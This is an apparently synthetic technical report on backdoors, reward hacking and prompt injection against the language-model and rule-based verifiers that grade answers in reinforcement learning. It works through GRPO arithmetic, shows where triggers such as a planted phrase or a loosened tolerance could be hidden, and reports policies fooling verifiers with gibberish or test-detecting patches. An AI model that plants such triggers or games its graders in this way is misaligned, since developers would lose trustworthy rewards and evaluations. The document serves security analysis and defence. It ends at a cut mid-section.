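# Backdoors in model-based answer verifiers for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

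## How a language model came to grade answers in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on questions with known correct answers. The model writes several responses to each question, an automatic verifier marks each one right or wrong, and the training algorithm makes the responses marked right more likely. In the best-known early work, the verifier was a program. Programs are poor at grading answers written as sentences, unusual formulas or quantities with units, so several research groups have used a second language model as the verifier instead.

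A backdoor in the verifier model would be a deliberately planted, hidden behaviour that makes it accept wrong answers when a particular text is present. The model in training would then be rewarded for wrong answers and might learn to keep producing that text. No published experiment appears to have planted a backdoor in a verifier that compares answers with a reference and then trained another model using its rewards. The existing evidence covers only parts of this process, and understanding it requires knowing how an answer is turned into a reward.

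### One problem, from prompt to update

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, traces the term RLVR to the training recipe of the Tülu 3 models. It credits RLVR's popularity to DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 reasoning model that combined verifiable rewards with the group relative policy optimization (GRPO) algorithm.

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) includes a problem in which the goal is to find β, given that α and β are acute angles with sin α = √5/5 and sin(α − β) = −√10/10. The dataset stores the reference answer, π/4. The policy, meaning the model in training, gets only the question and samples a group of responses, or rollouts. Huang and colleagues drew eight per question. Each rollout consists of reasoning followed by a final answer, normally inside a box command so that software can find it.

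The verifier is a function of three pieces of text, V(question, response, reference), that returns 1 if the response is correct and 0 if it is incorrect. A rule-based verifier extracts the final answer from the response and compares it with the reference. The most basic rules compare the two as strings, while better ones parse both expressions, simplify them and test whether they are mathematically equal.

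Suppose three rollouts end in π/4, one ends in 45°, and four end in wrong values. An angle of 45° is π/4, but Huang and colleagues show a rule-based verifier rejecting exactly this answer. The group therefore earns three ones and five zeros. GRPO converts each reward into an advantage, which measures how far the rollout did better or worse than its group:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / (std(r_1, …, r_G) + ε)

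Here r_i is the reward of rollout i, G is the number of rollouts in the group, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With three rewards of 1 and five of 0, the mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48. Each π/4 rollout gets an advantage of about +1.29, and every other rollout gets −0.77, including the one that gave the correct answer in degrees.

The algorithm then updates the policy. For every token in a rollout, it takes the ratio of the token's probability under the updated policy to its probability under the policy that sampled it, and multiplies that ratio by the rollout's advantage. It clips the ratio to limit how far one step can move the policy, and often adds a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. All the tokens in a rollout share one advantage, so a positive verdict reinforces the reasoning, the answer and any stray phrase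 in the text, whether or not they helped earn the reward.

The rejection of 45° is a false negative, a correct answer marked wrong. A false positive is a wrong answer marked correct. Suppose a more flexible verifier accepts 45° but also accepts one of the four wrong values. Five rollouts now earn 1, and each of them, including the wrong one, gets an advantage of about +0.77. The three rejected rollouts get −1.29. The formula uses only the verifier's rewards to judge correctness, so GRPO, as Gupta and Joshi put it, amplifies whatever the verifier accepts. If all eight rollouts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) set out to fix this limitation in *Hybrid Reinforcement*.

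Huang and colleagues used batches of 1,024 questions with eight rollouts each, which makes 8,192 verdicts per batch. People can read a sample of these verdicts, but they won't read all of them.

### Programs, tests and models

Gupta and Joshi sort verifiers into three families by what they compare a response with. Answer checkers, like the rule-based one in the example, match the final answer to a stored reference using string rules, numeric tolerances or symbolic algebra. Execution-based checkers run the response, for instance by running unit tests on a program or checking a proof in the proof assistant Lean. Model-based verifiers are language models that judge a response against a reference. Some are general-purpose models with a suitable prompt, and others are fine-tuned for this task.

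The older reward model scores the overall quality of a response on a continuous scale and usually learns from human preferences. A model-based verifier is instead given the correct answer and only has to decide whether the response's answer matches it. This narrower task may seem hard to corrupt, and much of the interest in backdoors is in whether it is.

Model-based verifiers come in two forms. A generative verifier writes out some reasoning and then its verdict. *Generative Verifiers* (2024), an early example, had a model write 32 rationales for checking a solution and averaged the scores, because any single rationale might contain a mistake. A discriminative verifier gives the verdict directly. xVerify, which Huang and colleagues classify as discriminative, is a fine-tuned version of ordinary chat models rather than a small classifier with its own architecture, and only its output format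 is different. An attacker planting a backdoor therefore has the same sort of weights to alter in either form.

### Why rules were not enough

The failure with 45° is typical. Rule-based verifiers mostly err by rejecting correct answers, because nobody can list in advance all the ways of writing one. Huang and colleagues give another case, in which the reference is the binomial coefficient C(n, 4) and the response is the equivalent expression n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24. Units cause similar trouble, since a verifier can match "3 hours" to "180 minutes" only if it can convert hours to minutes.

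The problem gets worse outside mathematics. For *General-Reasoner*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected about 230,000 questions with short verifiable answers from the web, so that they could train on physics, chemistry and finance as well as maths. They give three examples of correct answers that rules rejected. For the work done in pushing a box, the reference was 4.9 J and the response was 4.9 N·m, but J and N·m are two names for the same unit. For a line in space, the response listed the three coordinate expressions but left out "x =", "y =" and "z =". For two vapour pressures, the reference was "30.0 torr, 26.3 torr", and the response was a full sentence that named each substance and gave the second value as 26.32. A programmer could fix the rules for any one of these cases, but more questions would bring new ones.

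Long responses also make the answer harder to find. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) point out in *xVerify* that reasoning models produce intermediate results, revise their answers and sometimes contradict themselves, so a pattern search may pick up the wrong number. Even when the search extracts the right text, simple rules fail to match "one hundred" with "100".

Another reason is that whether two answers are equivalent depends on the question, so a program that compares only the two expressions gets some cases wrong. For *CompassVerifier*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had people record the reasons for their grading decisions and identified more than 30 recurring patterns. If a question asks how much a quantity fell, −5 and 5 may both be right. If it asks for an expression in simplest form, an unsimplified one is wrong even though it equals the reference. If the reference lists several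 acceptable answers and the question asks for only one, any one of them is enough.

Researchers hoped that better grading would train better models, and Liu and colleagues report a large effect. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, with different verifiers and tested it on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems. The untrained model scored 2.7 per cent, averaged over 32 attempts. Training raised the score to 8.9 per cent with the rule-based tool Math-Verify, 19.8 per cent with Qwen3-14B, a general chat model, and 21.2 per cent with their own 7-billion-parameter verifier. However, Liu and colleagues were testing their own verifier, and other groups have measured much smaller gains. On a set of hard-to-verify maths answers, Tao and colleagues also found one rule-based checker that recognised more of the correct answers than a trained verifier did. Still, the case for using models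 is strong where rules reject many correct answers, as they do on science questions.

### The open verifiers

Ma and colleagues judged that calling a frontier model for every verdict was too expensive for large training runs. Researchers instead trained small models to imitate the judgements of large ones and released the weights. Ma and colleagues made General-Verifier, Chen and colleagues made xVerify, and Liu and colleagues made CompassVerifier. The three models differ in their input text and their output.

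| Verifier | Input | Output | Starting weights | Source of the training labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-Verifier | Question, reference, short answer extracted from the response | Written reasoning, then true or false | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Gemini 2.0 |
| xVerify | Question, reference, full response | Correct or incorrect | 14 chat models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters | GPT-4o, with people rechecking disputed items and harder maths |
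| CompassVerifier | Question, reference, full response | Correct, incorrect or invalid | Qwen2.5 models of 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters | Mainly DeepSeek-V3 under several prompts, with people analysing the errors |

CompassVerifier's "invalid" label covers responses that break off, repeat themselves or refuse to answer, as well as questions with a defective reference answer. Liu and colleagues wanted a separate category because they think such responses are especially prone to reward hacking, in which a policy learns to get answers accepted without solving the problem. In General-Verifier's training pipeline, the verdict is only part of the reward. A response with no extractable answer scores −0.5. An accepted answer scores 1, minus a penalty of up to 0.5 that grows with the difference in length between the answer and the reference, so even a wordy accepted answer scores at least 0.5.

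Two other verifiers follow the same pattern. Su and colleagues published one in 2025, which Liu and colleagues list under Tencent's name. It is built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When Liu and colleagues gave this verifier and xVerify a prompt other than the one each had trained on, both stopped following the instructions altogether, so the template around the three texts is effectively part of the verifier. The other, TinyV, as Gupta and Joshi describe it, is a 1.5-billion-parameter model that the training system consults only when a rule has rejected an answer, and it can overturn the rejection. A verifier that combines a rule-based program and a model in this way is called a hybrid verifier.

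Several research groups have reused these checkpoints. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025), which argues for doing without a verifier, used General-Verifier for its main comparison runs and trained several Qwen3 models against it. Huang and colleagues also used General-Verifier in their training runs, and Tao and colleagues at Meta tested it. Chen and colleagues built xVerify to score models in evaluations, but Huang and colleagues later used it as a source of reward. An alteration to one public file could therefore reach several laboratories' training runs, and each laboratory would have good reason to trust a verifier that others had already used. None of this suggests that anyone tampered with any of these models.

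### Who uses models and who stays with rules

DeepSeek-R1 set the early example by using rule-based rewards. Gupta and Joshi, who consider that choice sound, say its developers made it because such rewards are harder to game. Huang and colleagues, writing about mathematics, still describe rules as the dominant choice among recent reasoning projects. Rules work best in maths because the answers are short and software can check many of them symbolically.

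Most groups that switched from rules to models did so to cover more subjects. Ma and colleagues, whose affiliations include the University of Waterloo and TikTok, switched because rules could not handle answers in science and finance. Liu and colleagues, at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, give much the same reason and add that rule-based grading needs new matching rules for every new task. Tao and colleagues, at Meta, used both methods. A rule first accepts or rejects each answer, and a reward model then adjusts scores only within the accepted group and within the rejected group. They chose this design because simply blending the two signals had made training unstable.

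Huang and colleagues end with similar advice. They recommend using rules where rules are both precise and complete, and elsewhere having a model review the answers that the rules reject. They prefer a discriminative model to a generative one because, in training runs, a policy learned to fool a fine-tuned generative verifier.

All of this comes from published research, which does not show how common model-based verifiers are in the largest commercial training runs. A paper from a company's laboratory shows that its researchers trained a model this way, but not whether the company trains its products the same way. The published work also covers a narrow range, since of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, most use maths, and few go beyond 32 billion parameters.

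### Backdoors, natural exploits and smuggled instructions

A backdoor is behaviour that somebody deliberately plants in a model and that appears only when the input text has a particular feature, called the trigger. The trigger might be a rare word, a common phrase, a formatting habit or a topic. In a verifier, it could be in any text the verifier reads, including the question.

In the example of the two angles, an attacker could fine-tune the verifier to accept any answer followed by the words "as required", without the people who run the training knowing the phrase. A rollout that ends in the wrong answer "π/3" would still earn 0, but one that ends in "π/3, as required" would earn 1. The verifier would grade answers without the phrase as before, so its accuracy on a benchmark that doesn't contain the phrase would stay the same.

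Verifiers also have weaknesses that nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi cite work in which language-model judges approved a response consisting of a single colon. In work by Huang and colleagues, a policy fooled the verifier by answering with a lone "{" or long runs of gibberish. These natural exploits are accidents of how the verifier learned. Gupta and Joshi call them "triggers" too, because they care about whether a policy can produce the feature, not how the weakness got there. The origin matters a good deal for security, however. Anyone can find a natural exploit, and a developer who probes with symbols and stock phrases has a fair chance of finding it first, but an attacker can choose a planted trigger to evade such probes.

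A third way to obtain a false positive, without changing the verifier's weights, is to include text in the response that is aimed at the verifier, such as an order to mark the answer correct. Huang and colleagues tested such prompt injections, as well as prefixes such as "As an AI assistant, I know the answer is correct". An injected instruction works through its ordinary meaning, because the verifier may fail to separate the material it is judging from the instructions it should follow. A planted trigger does not depend on its meaning, so it can be a phrase like "As required" that contains no instruction to the verifier.

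The distinction matters less once a rollout has its reward, because GRPO computes the same advantage from a 1 whether the cause was a planted phrase, an accidental weakness or an injected instruction. Training runs with natural exploits are therefore fair evidence about what happens after a policy has begun to produce a trigger, but much weaker evidence about whether it would ever begin. Policies found "{" and gibberish on their own because those verifiers happened to accept things a policy was likely to write. A planted phrase obscure enough to escape testing may also be one that the policy never writes.

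## Where a trigger could enter each kind of checker

Gupta and Joshi list four places where errors get into RLVR training: the reference answers, the answer extraction and settings, the checker itself, and any access that lets the policy alter the checker or its surroundings. They have honest mistakes in mind, but an attacker could use the same places. Which ones are open to an attacker depends on what the attacker supplies.

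### Who could tamper, and what for

The publisher of a verifier's weights is best placed to plant a backdoor. Publishers control every parameter and usually supply the prompt template as well. They need no access to the victim's policy, questions or computers, because the victim downloads the file and runs it. But they don't control what the policy writes, so they have to guess at a trigger it will produce. Somebody who takes over a publisher's account, or uploads a compressed copy of a popular verifier, is in much the same position.

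A supplier of training labels has less control. A dishonest supplier could label wrong answers as correct when they contain the phrase "as required", so that the developer's own fine-tuning teaches the verifier to accept wrong answers with that phrase. The developer would then publish the verifier in good faith. The experiments on poisoned judge models bear on how many such labels this takes.

Whoever writes a shared training environment supplies the questions, the reference answers or tests, and often the grading scripts. That person normally can't modify a verifier published by someone else, but may be able to corrupt the reward by changing a reference answer. If the stored answer to the problem of the two angles is changed from π/4 to π/3, a verifier with no backdoor will reward π/3. If only one of the eight rollouts ends in π/3, it gets a reward of 1 and an advantage of about +2.65.

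An insider at the laboratory can reach all of these parts and can also change which verifier file a run loads. Code changes usually leave a record in the version history, but this deters tampering only if somebody reads it.

An attacker's crudest aim is to spoil a training run. If the verifier accepts junk answers that contain a common phrase, the policy may learn to produce them, wasting the laboratory's compute. A team that also scores its model with a separate checker would probably notice.

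If the trigger is a topic in the question and the verifier accepts every response on that topic, all eight rollouts earn the same reward and the policy learns nothing from those questions. To teach a chosen wrong answer, the attacker therefore needs a verifier that accepts only that answer on those questions, and a policy that sometimes samples it. An environment author can get the same result more easily by falsifying the reference answers. A trigger in the response, such as "as required", is better suited to an attacker who wants wrong answers accepted on any question.

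An attacker may also want to inflate benchmark scores where the same verifier grades benchmarks. This is realistic, since xVerify has already been used both to reward models in training and to grade benchmarks. The attacker could submit a model that writes the trigger phrase, without any reinforcement learning. A laboratory could also mislead itself by training against a backdoored verifier and then measuring progress with it, because the reward and the benchmark score would rise together whether or not the answers improved.

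### What there is to alter

A checker has up to seven parts that somebody could tamper with. The table gives a hypothetical example for each.

| Part | Exact match | Symbolic comparison | Execution-based checker | Model-based verifier | Could a reader see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | A special case for one phrase | A parsing failure that counts as a match | Printed text that counts as a returned value | A missing verdict that counts as "correct" | Yes, but it may pass for an ordinary bug |
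| Configuration | An option that strips minus signs | A looser numeric tolerance | An outdated version of Lean | The name of a different checkpoint | Yes, if the reader knows what the setting does |
| Answer extraction | Any boxed answer counts, not only the last | Any boxed answer counts, not only the last | The harness runs files that the response should not control | The model gets the full response where a short answer would do | Yes |
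| Reference answers | A wrong stored answer | A wrong stored answer | A missing test or a misstated theorem | A wrong stored answer | Only by working through the problem |
| Prompt | None | None | None | An instruction to be lenient in certain cases | Yes |
| Weights | None | None | None | A learned response to the trigger | No |
| Training data | None | None | None | Wrong answers with the trigger, labelled correct | Only if the developer releases the data, and then only by searching it |

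The first four rows apply to every kind of checker. A model-based verifier needs code, settings and references just as a program does, so an attacker can tamper with it in all the same places and in three more.

### Exact match and symbolic comparison

An exact-match checker only compares two strings, so every false positive must come from the extraction, the clean-up before the comparison, or a wrong reference. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang et al., 2025) describes a rule-based checker that takes the last boxed expression in the response and tests whether it equals the reference numerically. If a small edit made the checker test any boxed expression instead of the last, a policy could box a dozen guesses and collect the reward when one of them was right.

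*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) catalogues short mistakes of this type, such as accepting the first number anywhere in a response or ignoring a second, contradictory answer. Ray wrote these bugs on purpose, to see whether fuzzing (generating awkward inputs automatically) would expose them. In a milder case, the open-source library math-verify accepted 10 of 60 completions that Ray had labelled incorrect. In all ten, the correct value appeared in the prose without a proper final answer. Ray's rules were stricter than the library's, so this is more a disagreement about what counts as an answer than a defect. Still, it shows how someone could loosen the rules deliberately and make it look like a reasonable choice.

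Deliberately wrong reference answers are even easier to mistake for accidents, because accidental errors are common. Gupta and Joshi cite errors in 11 per cent of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a coding benchmark, and in about 20 per cent of the labels in PRM800K, a set of graded reasoning steps in maths. Anyone can read these files, but spotting a wrong entry requires working out the correct one.

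Symbolic comparison adds a parser, numeric tolerances and several software dependencies. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) is the most detailed audit of these. It applies 43 transformations to 4,990 reference answers, 2,000 of them synthetic. Some transformations, such as adding a full stop, keep the meaning by construction, so any rejection is a false negative. Others, such as adding one to a number, change the meaning, so any acceptance is a false positive. Nobody has to judge individual cases, and Xin collected 307,420 verdicts on ordinary processors.

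Xin tested four configurations. A string normaliser derived from DeepSeek-Math accepted 95.2 per cent of the equivalent rewrites. A three-step cascade, which tries exact match, then numeric comparison, then symbolic algebra, accepted 87.3 per cent. The library math-verify accepted 79.9 per cent with its default settings, which read mathematical markup, and 53.8 per cent when Xin restricted it to plain expressions. The ranking is rough because Xin scored each configuration only on the categories it is supposed to handle. Without the synthetic answers, the range narrows to 57.5–88.3 per cent.

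The two math-verify configurations disagreed on 49.9 per cent of the pairs, so a single setting can reverse a large share of verdicts. Xin adds that papers almost never report this setting, so an insider could change it with little risk of discovery. However, these disagreements are about correct answers. Whitespace and punctuation caused 93 per cent of the default configuration's failures. Rejecting correct answers because they end in a full stop could slow or distort training, but it can't reward a policy for a wrong answer.

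The cascade had a flaw that can. Its numeric step accepts any answer within a relative tolerance of 10⁻⁴:

|answer − reference| / |reference| ≤ 0.0001

If the reference is 10,000, an answer of 10,001 has a relative error of exactly 0.0001 and passes. For smaller references, an error of one is always too large. Xin found that the cascade accepted every off-by-one answer when the reference was 10,000 or more and none when it was smaller. The other three configurations rejected them all. A reader of the code would see the tolerance at once and might well think it strict. By changing that one number to 10⁻², an attacker would get off-by-one answers accepted for references of 100 or more.

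This would be a clumsy backdoor because the size of the reference answer triggers the flaw, and the policy can't influence that size. The policy could learn to be careless with large numbers, but it couldn't make a wrong answer pass by adding a phrase to its response.

Xin also had to pin the version of one parsing component, because its behavior differs between versions. Someone who supplies such a component could change verdicts without touching the checker's code. Pinning the versions of all dependencies makes such a change visible, but it doesn't show that the pinned versions were sound to begin with.

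### Tests and proofs

Code is checked with a suite of tests instead of a reference answer, and the least noticeable way to tamper with the suite would be to leave out a test, since all test suites are incomplete. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) describes a patch in a public training set that passed its tests even though it removed the HTTPS and signature checks from a service that issues login tokens. Nothing suggests that anyone left this gap deliberately, but an environment author who wanted to reward insecure code would only have to omit the relevant test.

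Rajan measured how often such gaps occur in 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. A language model received the bug report, the tests to pass and the first 30 lines of the correct fix, and tried to write patches that would pass the tests without fixing the bug. Rajan ran the patches and compared the behaviour of those that passed with that of the correct fix. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, a patch that behaved differently passed the tests in 11 tasks (22.4 per cent). With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, the average over three runs was 57.8 per cent. It fell to 32.0 per cent when the attacker couldn't see the correct fix, which is closer to a policy's situation in training.

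A patch that behaves differently may be a legitimate alternative. Counting only differences on inputs mentioned in the bug report lowers the first two rates to 8.2 and 21.8 per cent. Other papers, including Gupta and Joshi's survey, still quote about 28.5 per cent from Rajan's first version. Rajan later withdrew three of the tasks behind that figure because only the correct fix passed them.

Some of the accepted patches look rather like backdoors in reverse, where the response detects the checker instead of the checker detecting a trigger in the response. One inspects the program's call stack and behaves differently only inside the two functions that test it.

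Proof checkers ought to be the hardest to attack. In Lean, a small core program called the kernel checks every step of a proof. But as Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) point out in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, the kernel certifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement, not that the statement captures the original problem. Lean's conventions make mistakes in the statement easy. For example, division by zero gives zero, and so does 2 − 3 when the numbers are typed as natural numbers. A statement with such a mistake can look normal to a mathematician who doesn't use Lean.

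Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks over 13 released versions of five Lean benchmarks, about 10,000 problems. The checks produced 4,833 warnings, 398 of them with machine-checkable proof that something was wrong. Several of the versions are copies of one another, so the totals aren't error rates. The team also asked language models to compare formal statements with the original problems, using 92 problems with known labels. GPT-5.2 caught 91 per cent of the errors, but only 24 per cent of its warnings were right, so a human reviewer would still have to sort through the false ones.

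The name of a Lean axiom could also serve as a trigger. Lean accepts axioms without proof, and any later proof may cite them by name. All 199 of the axiom warnings came from one benchmark, ProverBench. If an attacker hid a false axiom in an imported file, a proof that cited it could establish anything. This would be a true backdoor in a program, but it would be easy to find, because Lean has a command that lists every axiom a proof depends on. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend that graders check this list.

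Some loopholes leave no such trace. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, a bug in the "apply?" tactic (a tactic is a command that builds part of a proof) let some proofs appear to succeed without ordinary kernel checking. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained with reinforcement learning, relied on this bug. An attacker who knew of a similar bug would only need to keep an environment on the old version.

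### What the weights add

For a model-based verifier, the answer extraction determines where an attacker can place a trigger and how long it can be. A trigger for General-Verifier has to fit inside the short extracted answer, and the length penalty reduces the reward if the trigger is long. A trigger for xVerify or CompassVerifier could appear anywhere in thousands of words of reasoning.

The prompt is ordinary text, so anyone who opened the file would see an instruction to be lenient. A trigger in the weights is harder to spot because no line in them corresponds to "accept if the response contains this phrase". A laboratory can use a checksum to confirm that it has the file the publisher released, but not that the publisher was honest. Comparing two releases helps little, since fine-tuning typically shifts a great many parameters slightly, and the differences don't translate into rules.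 Everyone also has to trust the company that released the starting weights, often Qwen.

A planted trigger would also be harder to notice in a language-model verifier, because ordinary errors are more common there. Gupta and Joshi report the error rates that Cai and colleagues measured on MATH-500, a set of maths problems. The rule-based checker rejected 10.4 per cent of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. The language-model verifier rejected 16.2 per cent of correct answers and accepted 33.6 per cent of wrong ones. In the training setup that Cai and colleagues describe, the model is given the problem and the solution but no reference answer. If the measurement used the same inputs, part of the gap comes from the difficulty of grading without an answer key, and a reference-based verifier might do better.

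If ten out of 1,000 wrong answers contained a planted trigger, the rule-based checker would accept ten where it had accepted none, and somebody would investigate. The language model would accept about 343 instead of about 336. How well ordinary errors hide the trigger depends on the verifier, however. Gupta and Joshi also cite a reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, that accepted just 2 per cent of wrong answers in one test while rejecting 39.2 per cent of correct ones.

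### Are programs safe?

Gupta and Joshi mention an earlier survey that presents RLVR as effectively eliminating reward hacking, because a policy cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker. Rajan's results and the "apply?" bug count heavily against this claim. Gupta and Joshi also mention a paper that calls exact match unhackable. This is nearly right about the comparison of two strings, but it leaves out answer extraction and the reference answers.

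People can inspect a program's logic but not a model's. If a line of code made a checker accept the phrase "as required", a text search would find it, and the version history would show when the line was added and under whose name. One correction would then remove it for everybody. None of this is possible when the phrase is encoded in a model's weights.

The advantage exists only if people do the inspecting, and even careful work misses faults. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro, another coding benchmark, spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks. Rajan then attacked 100 tasks from the repaired version and found 23 that still accepted a wrong patch. Repairs can also introduce new faults. When Rajan had a language model write new tests to block known exploits, 61.9 per cent of the tests that gave a clear result rejected the correct fix.

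A reviewer who finds a loose tolerance or a missing test in a program-based checker can correct it, but can't easily tell whether somebody put it there deliberately. An attacker who targets such a checker therefore has reason to imitate common bugs. This limits the attacker to triggers that anybody looking for common bugs could find, whereas a trigger in a model's weights can be any phrase the attacker chooses.

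### From an audit to a training run

These audits all examine a checker on a fixed set of responses. Xin's rewrites are not a policy's own outputs, and Xin ran no training. Rajan's attackers were trying to cheat, often with the correct fix in front of them. These methods may find loopholes that no policy ever reaches.

Gupta and Joshi suspect that static audits can also understate the exploitable false positives, because a policy changes as it learns. They cite a verifier that works without reference answers and correctly rejected 68 per cent of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17 per cent from a strong one. They add that nobody has measured the effect directly in reinforcement learning.

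An audit that finds the right loopholes may still not show how much damage they do. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 short programming tasks. One set of runs based rewards on the original tests (about three per task), and another added about 105 extra tests per task. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 solutions to each task and noted which passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. This audit predicted quite well on which tasks the model would later be rewarded for wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Yet the model trained with the stricter tests scored only 0.20 percentage points higher on new tasks. The runs were short and the model was small, so the effect could be larger in other settings.

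Zhang's audit worked because the untrained model's 16 samples already included the wrong programs. An audit of the same design would miss a planted phrase that doesn't occur in those samples, and so would an average error rate. Cai and colleagues define the false-positive rate as a single probability for every wrong answer, and they acknowledge that phrases which sway a verifier break this assumption. In Xin's test, the cascade accepted 16 per cent of off-by-one answers on average, but the true rate was zero for small references and 100 per cent for large ones. A backdoor would be a more extreme case of this uneven error rate.

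## What theory says about when a trigger reaches the trained model

Theorists have mostly studied verifier errors that occur at random, and under that assumption training tolerates quite a bad verifier. Much of this theory does not apply to backdoors, because a policy can learn to write a trigger but cannot make a random error more likely by what it writes. A backdoor may therefore do harm even if it adds only a handful of false positives to several hundred.

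### Random errors mostly slow learning

Suppose a verifier accepts a fraction ρ₀ of wrong answers and rejects a fraction ρ₁ of correct ones, and nothing else about a response affects the chance of an error. Let r* be the oracle reward, meaning the reward that a fully trusted check would give, and r̃ the reward that the verifier gives. Cai and colleagues show that on average

E[r̃ | r*] = ρ₀ + (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁) r*

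GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which removes the constant ρ₀ and leaves the oracle reward multiplied by J = 1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁, known as Youden's index. J is the share of correct answers the verifier accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. It is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness, and negative for one that accepts wrong answers more often than correct ones. With the MATH-500 error rates given earlier, J is about 0.90 for the rule-based checker and 0.50 for the language model.

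Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, modelled what GRPO does with such a verifier. They treat the possible responses to a question as a few recurring approaches, some correct and some wrong, and follow p, the total probability of the wrong ones. With one approach of each kind, p changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Apart from J, every quantity on the right is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. If J is positive, wrong answers die out. If J is zero, the policy drifts, and if J is negative, wrong answers take over. Rad and colleagues sum this up as "rate, not fate": as long as J is positive, noise changes how long training takes but not where it ends. By their estimate, a verifier with J = 0.5 needs roughly twice as many steps as a perfect one.

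They tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems and flipping the verdicts at random. The untrained model solved about 12.8 per cent of the validation problems. After 1,410 steps, it solved 20.8 per cent with clean verdicts, 18.6 per cent with J = 0.7, 13.4 per cent with J = 0 and 0.16 per cent with J = −0.1. The direction of learning changed where the theory predicts. The claim about where training ends is less well supported, because the runs stopped after two passes through the data, when those with noisy verdicts still trailed the clean one.

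Even when errors are random, J alone does not determine their effect on training. Gupta and Joshi point out that scaling by J is exact only if the algorithm just subtracts the mean, whereas GRPO also divides by σ. In Rad and colleagues' runs with J = 0.3, the model reached 16.0 per cent when all the errors were false negatives and 14.6 per cent when all were false positives. Putting the starting accuracy into their formula gives a σ of about 0.19 with false negatives and 0.44 with false positives, so the initial push towards correct answers is more than twice as strong with false negatives. To explain the gap, Rad and colleagues instead cite their result for the last stage of training, but that result favours the verifier without false negatives, and these runs were far from that stage.

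The theory's predictions also held reasonably well for one set of errors that nobody injected. The weak test suites that Zhang studied accepted some wrong programs, but on average they accepted correct programs more often, so J was positive. As the theory predicts, the wrong programs did not become more common during training in any of the three model families. Zhang still warns against judging a reward by averages, because the harm was uneven across tasks.

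### The policy can change the error rate

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) distinguishes random noise, which depends only on whether the answer is correct, from systematic errors, which depend on what the question or response contains. The error rates of random noise stay the same throughout training, but those of systematic errors can change because the policy may learn to produce or avoid whatever causes them.

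Suppose a verifier is perfect except that it accepts any response containing "as required". If the policy writes the phrase in 1 of every 1,000 wrong answers, the false-positive rate is 0.001 and J is 0.999. If the policy later writes it in 9 of every 10 wrong answers, J falls to 0.1, although the verifier's weights have not changed. J therefore depends on the current policy as well as the verifier, so a developer who measures it before training learns little about its later value.

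J is no more helpful for a verifier that already makes many mistakes. For the language model with a J of about 0.50, a trigger in one per cent of wrong answers lowers J by less than 0.01, which implies a delay too small to notice.

When errors depend on content, a covariance term remains in Cai and colleagues' formulas. It roughly measures how much the errors tend to coincide with particular text, which the update then reinforces. An average error rate gives no information about this term.

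### One trigger in a group of eight

The GRPO formula shows how strongly a single update would reinforce a trigger. If the verifier accepts k of eight responses, each accepted response has an advantage of √((8 − k)/k) and each rejected one has −√(k/(8 − k)), ignoring the small constant ε.

Suppose two of the eight answers are correct and one wrong answer carries the trigger. The backdoored verifier accepts all three, and each gets an advantage of about +1.29. With a sound verifier, the two correct answers would each get about +1.73 and the triggered one about −0.58. The backdoor rewards the wrong answer and weakens the reinforcement of the correct ones.

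If all eight answers are wrong, a sound verifier produces no update. If one of them contains the trigger, the backdoored verifier gives it an advantage of about +2.65 and each of the other seven about −0.38. The table shows the advantage of a single wrong response with the trigger. The values are calculated from the formula, not measured.

| Correct answers among the other seven | Advantage with a sound verifier | Advantage with the backdoored verifier |
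|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +2.65 |
| 1 | −0.38 | +1.73 |
| 2 | −0.58 | +1.29 |
| 4 | −1.00 | +0.77 |
| 6 | −1.73 | +0.38 |
| 7 | −2.65 | 0 |

Training pushes the policy towards the trigger most strongly on questions the policy can't solve, where it also has no correct answers to learn from instead. On easy questions, training reinforces the trigger little or not at all, but the trigger cancels a penalty that would have taught the policy to avoid the wrong answer. A training set full of very hard questions would therefore help an attacker more than an easy one.

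Variants of GRPO change these numbers without removing the effect. Gupta and Joshi describe Dr. GRPO, which does not divide by the standard deviation. The trigger's advantage would then be 0.875 when the other seven answers are wrong and 0.625 when two of them are correct, so hard questions matter less than under GRPO. Another variant, DAPO, discards groups whose rewards are all equal. It would normally discard a group of eight wrong answers, but would keep the group if one response contained the trigger.

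### How often the trigger has to appear

Training can reinforce a trigger only if the policy writes it. In Rad and colleagues' equation, an approach with zero probability stays at zero, because the algorithm can only reinforce responses that the policy samples. A language model gives almost any phrase some tiny probability, so in practice reinforcement depends on whether the trigger appears during the run.

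A run of 500 steps, with 128 questions per step and eight rollouts per question, produces 512,000 rollouts. If the developer reads 5,000 responses from the same policy before training, and the phrase's frequency stays constant, simple probability gives the following figures.

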